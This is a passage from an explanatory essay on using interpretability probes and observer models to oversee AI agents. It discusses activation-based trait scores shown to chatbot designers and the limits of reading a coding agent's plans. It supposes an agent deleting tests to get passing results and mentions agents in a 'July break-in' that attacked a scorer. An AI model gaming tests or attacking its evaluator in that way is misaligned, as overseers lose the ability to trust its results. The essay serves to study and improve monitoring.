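The observer's advantage seems to come partly from sharing the assistant's weights. Two larger models with the same training but none of the assistant's internal information scored only 0.684 and 0.647. *Would This Change Your Answer?* had found evidence against such an advantage, because a second model learned to predict the first as well as the first predicted itself. The two studies tested different models on different questions, so whether a model has special access to its own behaviour may depend on what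 the overseer wants to know.

An observer like this could help the developer when the surrounding program holds a tool call for approval. She could ask whether the proposed edit was a way to cheat on the tests, and might get a yes. But only 40 of the observer's test cases concerned coding agents, and every scored question was about something the assistant had already written. In training, the observer did learn to answer questions about what the assistant would do next. It would be worth testing whether it can do this ten steps ahead in a coding job.

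### A display of internal scores

An accurate reading of a model's internals helps with oversight only if it improves someone's predictions. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) ran one of the few experiments that showed internal readings to ordinary users. They recruited 80 people online to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its standing instructions. Before talking to their chatbot, 42 participants saw a chart of its personality traits, as predicted from its activations. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

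The researchers calculated scores for eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. For each pair, a language model wrote 40 situations to respond to and five sets of two opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The chatbot's model, the small Llama-3.2-3B, responded to every combination, giving 400 responses per pair, and a second model checked that each response showed the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result, b, is a direction in activation space. For the empathy pair, it runs from "unempathetic" to "empathetic".

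To score a participant's chatbot, they took the activations at the last token of its instructions, a, and measured how far these pointed in that direction:

score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

For example, if the activations were only two numbers long, with a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), the score would be (6 + 4) / 5, or 2. The researchers divided each score by the highest score they got from instructions designed to express the trait as strongly as possible. If the highest score was 4, the chart would show the chatbot as 50% empathetic.

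The researchers tested the scores on instructions that a language model had written to express each trait at one of five levels. For empathy, toxicity and three other traits, the level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores. For sycophancy it accounted for just over half, and for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, only 34%. The scores were weakest on these two traits, which were among the three included for safety. The test shows only that the scores reflect the level written into the instructions, and doesn't show that the chatbot will behave that way in conversation.

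Before seeing any scores, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic and serious they would be. Still, participants who expected more of a trait generally had chatbots that scored higher on it, so they weren't simply guessing.

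Karny and colleagues compared people's predictions with the internal scores, not with the conversations, so it would be too strong to say that people misjudged how their chatbots behaved. They also acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

Participants liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. After talking to their chatbot, those who had seen the chart trusted the chatbot more than the others did, with an average of 5.60 compared with 5.13. But they didn't revise their instructions more often or feel more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots. Karny and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict the traits again, so we don't know whether the chart made their predictions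 more accurate.

The difference in trust is also modest evidence. It was the only significant result among ten comparisons of survey answers. The change in trust from before to after the conversation didn't differ between the groups, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone saw the chart.

If the effect is real, it should worry designers of oversight tools. Suppose a display of internal scores reassures the developer, and her estimate of the chance that the agent's next step will do harm falls from 5% to 2%. She should stop the agent when that chance is above 2.5%, so she now lets it continue, although she can't predict its behaviour any better than before. In Wright's convoy experiments, the groups that accepted more wrong suggestions also reported more trust.

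Karny and colleagues see the extra trust more favourably. They argue that participants trusted the chatbot because they could see how their instructions affected it, and that the chart didn't make them overconfident, since their confidence in their own predictions didn't rise. But if that confidence didn't rise, it's hard to say what the extra trust was based on. The chart did give one participant a useful warning. It showed that the chatbot gave little priority to the honesty the participant had asked for, and the chatbot then stated something false. A better test would count how often people act on such a warning, in a task where ignoring it leads to a worse result. The researchers suggest harder tasks, longer use and prompts that make people stop and think about the chart.

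### Plans that no single reading contains

The researchers took their readings after the chatbots' instructions were complete. A coding agent's situation, however, changes with every test run, which may be the main obstacle to reading its plans.

Suppose an evaluator restarts the agent 100 times from the same context, and it deletes the tests in 25 of the runs. The activations at the starting point are practically the same every time, so no reading at that point can distinguish the 25 runs from the other 75. With a perfect reading, the developer could learn that the chance of a deletion was 25%, but not whether the agent would delete the tests in a particular run, because that depends on tokens the surrounding program hasn't yet drawn.

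The agent's activations may also contain nothing about a situation it hasn't reached. While it is still repairing the first test, it may not represent what it would do if the last two kept failing. What it would do depends on the whole model, including weights that don't affect how it processes the current text. In Sokoban, by contrast, the agent could work out the rest of the level at the start because nothing unexpected could happen.

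Other parts of the plan may lie outside the model, in a saved file or in the activations of another agent that is doing part of the job. Suppose the agent saves a to-do list in a file, and the last item is "Tidy up the test list". An hour later, while the agent is fixing a time zone error, its activations may contain no sign of that item. Once it opens the file again, the item could determine its next edit. The developer would learn more from reading the file than from any probe. She could also read it without the vendor's help, whereas reading a commercial agent's activations generally requires the company that runs the model to provide access or take the readings itself.

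Better ways of reading activations won't remove this obstacle, though they are arriving quickly. Many researchers believed that most single neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude through a second model that imitates it imperfectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can trace how a model produces an output through its ordinary neurons, using about as few parts as they would with specially trained features. The method finds groups of neurons that help cause a particular output.

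If this holds across models, researchers may be able to work directly with the model they want to understand. But a neuron that responds to lists of tests would probably be active whether the agent was about to add a setting or remove a test. To tell the two apart, the developer would need to know how a large number of neurons combine to produce the edit. Even then, the neurons can't contain the result of a test run that hasn't happened.

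Repeated readings could still be useful, because an agent's goal may last longer than any particular plan. The developer could have a probe check after every step whether the agent's activity looks more like repairing code or more like getting a good test result by any means, and pause the agent when the reading shifts. She wouldn't need to know at the start whether it will delete the tests. Bush and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when successive readings showed their Sokoban agent giving up one route and adopting another. In the July break-in, the agents showed interest in the scorer at least a day before the attack, so a warning could have come in time.

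None of these studies tried this on a long job with tools. The shopping tasks, at 15 steps, came closest. On longer jobs, false alarms would be a serious problem. If a probe gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps, a harmless run of 500 steps will produce five on average. To get only one in 20 such runs, an overseer would need a probe that is wrong on one harmless step in 10,000. She could reduce false alarms by requiring several high readings in a row, but this could miss a harmful action that takes only one step, such as deleting the tests.

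A probe for changes of goal would also need training examples, and researchers would have to make sure that it had learned to recognise the change itself. Late in a long run, the context is longer, more repairs have failed, and the agent is reading different files. A probe could detect any of these differences instead and raise an alarm late in every difficult job. Researchers could test it on equally long and difficult runs in which the agent kept its original goal, and then alter the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.
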